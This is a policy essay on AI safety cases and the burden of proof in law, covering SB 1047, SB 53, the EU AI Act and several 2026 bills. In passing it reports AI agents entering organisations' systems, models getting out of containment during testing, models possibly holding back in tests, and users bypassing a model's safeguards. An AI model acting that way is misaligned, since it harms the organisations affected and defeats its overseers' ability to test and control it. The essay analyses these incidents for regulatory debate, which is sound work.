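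### Confirmation bias and numbers based on judgement

Even an honest author can produce a bad safety case, because someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

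OpenAI's dissent report is meant to counter this tendency by assigning someone to argue the opposite. Anthropic's August report includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude. An AI may well catch errors that tired people miss in a 186-page document, but it is a questionable choice of independent critic when the question is whether models like it can be trusted. A regulator could instead pay an outside team to write the strongest case that the model is dangerous, and require the developer to answer it point by point.

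The numbers in a safety case still depend on judgement, even after counter-arguments are considered. The invented 90% probability that the list of dangers is complete could as easily have been 70%, which would have lowered confidence in the whole case from 75% to 58%. Words such as "somewhat unlikely" avoid false precision, but two readers may understand them differently. Asking more insiders may not help, because METR's earlier research showed how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's.

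Incidents can serve as a check on such judgements only if developers reopen the safety case when one occurs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the company at first found only three of the four incidents in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. The company's first search used an AI agent and missed some of the relevant transcripts, which Anthropic found only while gathering material to share with METR.

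Preparing for an outside review exposed a mistake that the company's own search had missed. This is encouraging for dangers that cause small incidents first, but a pandemic might come without that warning.

### Which steps a proof could strengthen

Some steps in a safety case concern ordinary software, and engineers could prove these instead of relying on evidence. In the biological example, they could prove that every request to the company's service passes through the filters before it reaches the model. This rule resembles the one for the login program, and proving it could prevent some gaps of the kind that went unnoticed at Anthropic, depending on their cause. Engineers could also prove that an agent can't open a network connection, that nobody can alter its records through the software, and that training pauses when an alert goes unanswered.

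A computer could also check the structure of the argument. If the author writes the claims in formal logic, a program can check whether the top claim follows from the sub-claims, which would reveal a missing step. It can't check whether the sub-claims are true.

Proofs about the model's internal workings would be more valuable. *Affirmative safety* divides the task into finding a statement that would be good evidence of safety if true, and then proving it. For example, a proof that a model always reports what it believes would remove much of the doubt about whether it held back in tests. But researchers have not yet found a satisfactory way to state this formally for a powerful model, so they can't begin to prove it.

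With the invented figures, if a proof that every request goes through the filters raised the reviewer's confidence in that claim from 90% to 99%, confidence in the whole case would rise only from 75% to 78%. Most of the remaining doubt concerns whether the filters recognise danger, what novices can do in a laboratory, and whether anyone has overlooked a threat. A company could reduce that doubt more with a larger trial and better attackers than with another proof about its software.

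## Writing the requirement into law

A law has to assign the burden of proof, because even a thorough review can leave officials unsure whether a model is dangerous. In October 2026, METR judged that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low but that the company had not shown this. Those models could stay in use under a law that allows any release unless somebody demonstrates danger, but not under one that requires the developer to demonstrate safety.

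### Who has to show what

| Legal design | Who must show what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes how it assesses risk, but nobody has to find this convincing | California's SB 53 |
| Reasonable care | The state shows a court that the developer was careless | The final version of California's SB 1047 |
| Power to block | The government shows a court that a particular model is dangerous | Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 |
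| Approval on evidence | The developer shows before release that the model is safe enough | The MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill of December 2026 |
| Approval on proof | The developer supplies a proof of safety, or a proved limit on the risk | Tegmark's 2023 proposal |

No government, including those of California, New York and the European Union, requires a formal proof of safety before advanced AI is deployed. The main AI safety bills in the US Congress wouldn't require one either.

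A duty of reasonable care lets the company decide whether to release a system but exposes it to lawsuits. American lawyers often explain the duty with a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand, under which a defendant was careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and would prevent a catastrophe that does $10 billion of damage. Skipping it is careless if the chance of the catastrophe is one in 100, since the expected damage is $100 million, but reasonable if the chance is one in 10,000, since the expected damage is then $1 million. Experts on AI could easily disagree by that much, and a developer can't know in advance whom a court will believe.

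### How California weakened SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version asked the developer of a very large model to make a "positive safety determination", which required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that could kill many people. The developer also had to determine that the model would not come close to such a capability, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*. A developer who couldn't make the determination could still go ahead, but had to secure the model and put safeguards on its dangerous abilities, among other duties.

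This standard was demanding, especially before training, when nobody can measure what the model will be able to do. But it required only a reasonable belief, not a proof.

By June the standard had become "reasonable assurance", which the bill distinguished from certainty. Some people inside the industry wanted a strict law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned that people could lose control of AI systems, possibly resulting in human extinction.

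Most of their employers, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Developers of open-weight models feared being held responsible for what other people did with their models. Anthropic objected to letting the state punish a company before any harm had occurred.

Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's suggestions in August. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, rather than to give assurance of safety. This reversed the burden of proof, because developers no longer had to produce evidence of safety and could wait for the state to produce evidence of carelessness.

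The concessions did not win over the opponents. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to one. It passed the weaker final version by 30 to nine, after the Assembly approved it by 48 to 16, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He also warned that it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

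His point about small models supports covering more models rather than none. A year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on large models and large companies, so the size threshold was probably not the decisive objection. SB 53 did, however, drop the duty to keep the risk below any particular level.

### What existing laws require

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

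The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that weakened the law and brought it close to California's, although it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois legislators went further in 2026 by passing a bill that requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

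Definitions can narrow such laws considerably. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that in the California and New York laws, the deaths or damage that make a risk catastrophic must come from a single incident. A model that helped cause 100 separate attacks, each killing five people, would not meet California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A federal draft from June 2026 leaves out the single-incident condition.

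The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must reduce any risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. Developers who sign it decide in advance what risks they consider acceptable, go ahead only if they judge that a model stays within those limits, and explain this judgement in a report to the European Commission.

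The report resembles a safety case, which makes the European system the closest of these to approval based on evidence. But the developer chooses the limit and judges whether the model meets it, and the Commission doesn't have to approve the report before the model is released. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

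### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

Early in 2026, some officials in the Trump administration talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much milder, setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, both texts rule out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

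The order also directs agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and use it to decide which models the scheme covers, as the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A developer therefore can't look up the standard its model has to meet.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the government acted after discovering that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The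 government let Anthropic restore the models on 1 July.

People have found ways around the safeguards of many other models, so the same reason could have justified withdrawing those too. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, calls the action "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious", partly because the government used export controls to stop Americans from using an American model at home. Anthropic could not have prepared for the decision by collecting evidence, because nobody had told it what evidence would be enough.

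A White House group called the SI Force has since asked for more, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Bills that would let the government block a model

Anthropic itself wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes that developers test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk and hire an independent evaluator to review their conclusions. A government agency could act if the developer had skipped these steps, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if either assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, ban further releases until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

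The framework offers several ways to limit the agency's power, such as making it go to court or letting it act only on the listed violations and not on its own assessment of risk. Under the second limit, a dangerous model would stay on the market if the developer and the evaluator both missed the danger, even if government scientists had found it.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

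To block the model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

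This is almost the reverse of requiring a proof of safety. The "imminent" condition is especially hard to meet for biological risk, because a terrorist might need a year to turn a model's advice into a weapon, and during that year the government might know only that the model gives dangerous advice. The draft also lets evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

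An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That is partly right, because the framework listed court enforcement as an option. But it also suggested exploring licences for evaluators, and opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a rigorous federal one. After the criticism, Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. A company that had just lost two products without a hearing had good reason to want a judge involved, but that doesn't mean the judge should presume the model is safe.

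The bills that appeared in Congress over the next two months are stronger. Hashim and colleagues compare three of them, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
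- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet safety standards that the government set.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards.

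A regulator that can set standards could start requiring proofs where engineers can supply them, such as proofs about the software that confines an AI agent, without another act of Congress. The SAFE AI Act might allow this, but Anthropic's October draft would not, because it does not let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model.

The effect of such a law depends heavily on whether the regulator has enough staff to evaluate the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory government evaluation before release, in which the developer may release the model if the evaluators miss a deadline. If the agency could properly evaluate 10 models a year and companies submitted 20, half would reach the public without a finished evaluation. Without the deadline, those models would have to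 wait in a queue.

Britain has no comparable law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, finds ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including no definition of acceptable risk, no statutory power to examine models and no power to stop a release. The AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. The fifth gap is an "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". The committee may not mean formal proofs, because it also calls this "pre-release safety evidence" in a chapter title, which could include tests and safety cases.

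### Whether AI should be approved like drugs

Tegmark and the officials who wanted an "FDA for AI" took drug approval as their model. The thalidomide case shows the model's appeal. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, which was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve it because she found the evidence of safety inadequate. Doctors abroad then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Kelsey could not have proved to a court in 1960 that the drug was dangerous, but she could keep it off the American market because the company had to satisfy her that it was safe.

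But good evidence from the company would have satisfied her. Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show through well-controlled trials that a drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe. No regulator asks for a mathematical proof that a drug can't harm anyone, and nobody could supply one, for the same reason that nobody can prove a new virus harmless to every human body.

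Drug trials leave considerable risk. Companies typically test a new drug on a few thousand people. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect nearly one patient in 1,000, or nearly 10,000 of the ten million people who might later take the drug. Regulators accept this risk because they can keep monitoring a drug after approving it and correct their mistakes. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

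An AI catastrophe might be irreversible. It would also harm people who never chose to use the model, whereas a patient usually accepts a drug's risks in return for its benefits. Unlike patients taking a drug, attackers search for a model's worst failures, so trials are weaker evidence about AI catastrophes than about drug side effects.

The FDA also approves a drug for stated uses, and it accepts severe side effects from a cancer treatment that it would not accept from a headache pill. A general model has thousands of uses, and its regulator would have to weigh all their benefits against one set of risks. The comparison with drugs is a good argument for putting the burden on developers and for independent review, but not for requiring a proof. Anyone who wants to require one has to argue that AI is more dangerous than drugs.

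### The case for making developers show safety first

Supporters of strict laws argue that courts and markets correct mistakes only after someone has suffered. That is tolerable for a faulty car, but a pandemic could kill millions before anyone sued. A company also doesn't bear the full cost of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would earn $5 billion by releasing a model now, and that the release has a 0.5% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $25 billion, five times the gain. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2.5 billion. Even with the threat of a lawsuit, the company can expect to profit from the release, while others bear most of the expected damage.

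Competition adds to the problem, because a cautious company may lose customers to a careless one. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage. In September 2026, a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate for mandatory government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that companies decide how far voluntary openness extends (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were already discussing a bill that would impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Those talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

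These arguments strongly support requiring developers to produce evidence of safety before release. They support requiring formal proof only if weaker evidence can't reduce the risk enough.

### The case against

Keeping a useful model off the market can also lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose that a new model would save 50,000 people a year by helping doctors, and that a legal requirement delays it by a year. Judged only by lives saved, the delay is worthwhile if the requirement reduces expected deaths from catastrophe by more than 50,000. If the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, the requirement would have to cut its probability by more than 50 percentage points, which is implausible. If it would kill ten million, the cut would have to be more than half a percentage point. If it would kill all eight billion people, a cut of just over one in 160,000 would be enough. People who disagree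 about the law often disagree about which of these catastrophes is possible.

Another objection is that an official who can block a model can use that power to punish a company or reward its rival. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the events of June 2026 as part of a shift towards "ad hoc government control". On 5 June, a week before the withdrawal, a separate directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over such limits.

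In principle, a proof requirement leaves less room for favouritism, since a proof checker gives the same answer whoever submits the proof. But somebody must still approve the specification and the world model. And if the law required a proof that no company could supply, the government would face strong pressure to grant exemptions. The official who granted them would have more discretion than any of the bills in Congress would allow.

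Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, opposed SB 1047 and has argued that laws should target harmful conduct instead of models. He accepts some rules for developers and has drafted a transparency statute. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. A fraudulent email can have the same text as an honest one and do harm only through the link it contains. A model that sees only the text can't tell them apart, but an email provider that checks the link can. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

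In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that a government can't enforce limits on how people use a dangerous model once they have it, let alone limits on the model itself. Each side is right about different dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well for fraud, because email providers and banks can stop many attempts and a few successes are tolerable. It works less well for an AI agent that breaks into a company during a test, as happened in 2026, because no user has misused the model. It also depends on strong defences outside the model, which are still incomplete for biological attacks.

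### If no proof is possible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, agrees with the sceptics that nobody will be able to prove the most powerful systems safe, but he concludes that nobody should build them. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he notes that no one has formally shown that people could control a superintelligent system, and collects arguments from several fields that full control is impossible. He would still allow narrow tools, such as a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins.

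If a failure could end humanity, the fact that nobody has a proof of safety now may be enough to justify Yampolskiy's policy. The policy doesn't depend on such a proof being impossible, which would be hard to show, and the known limits on verification don't rule out a proof about a particular system. His critics can answer that people have built every powerful technology without a proof of safety. That reply is convincing for dangers that begin with small accidents, which engineers can learn from, but not for those where the first serious accident could end humanity.

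The disagreement is therefore mainly about what kind of system people are building. People who expect AI to remain a tool that its makers can switch off will find Yampolskiy's ban extreme, while those who expect it to outwit its makers will find a safety case inadequate even if many experts have signed it.

### Reaching internal use, foreign developers and open weights

Some laws and bills also cover models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make them publish how they decide on internal use, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would go further and have models tested before internal deployment.

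Even that might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing its models when they got out. A law would have to require secure containment before the tests begin. Inspectors also can't easily tell from outside what a company is running on its own computers. They would need access to its records, or employees who can report a violation without losing their jobs.

Foreign developers are easier to regulate if they want to sell in the country making the rules. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based. But a small country has less power over a company that can do without its market. The British committee notes that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and so beyond Britain's jurisdiction. It is now collecting evidence on a global safety convention, which Britain could pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027.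 A formal proof would help here, because a British inspector could check a Chinese company's proof without trusting the company or its government.

Open-weight models are the hardest to control. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. By comparison, the FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about ten months after it accepts the application. If a regulator took ten months to review a closed model and open-weight developers matched it in three, people could download an equally capable model seven months before they could legally buy the reviewed one.

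The gap might widen if closed models came out later, because some developers train their models on better models' answers. So a slow review could delay both closed and open-weight models. But a government can't count on this, since open-weight developers also make their own discoveries.

A government can still require approval before a company within its reach publishes a model's weights, and can stop large businesses from using unapproved models. Ball's draft statute would treat anyone who substantially modifies a model's weights as the developer of the new version, so a company that removed the safeguards could not blame the original maker. A terrorist with a downloaded copy would ignore these rules. To stop him, a government would need defences that work whichever model he uses, such as screening DNA orders and securing the computers he might attack.
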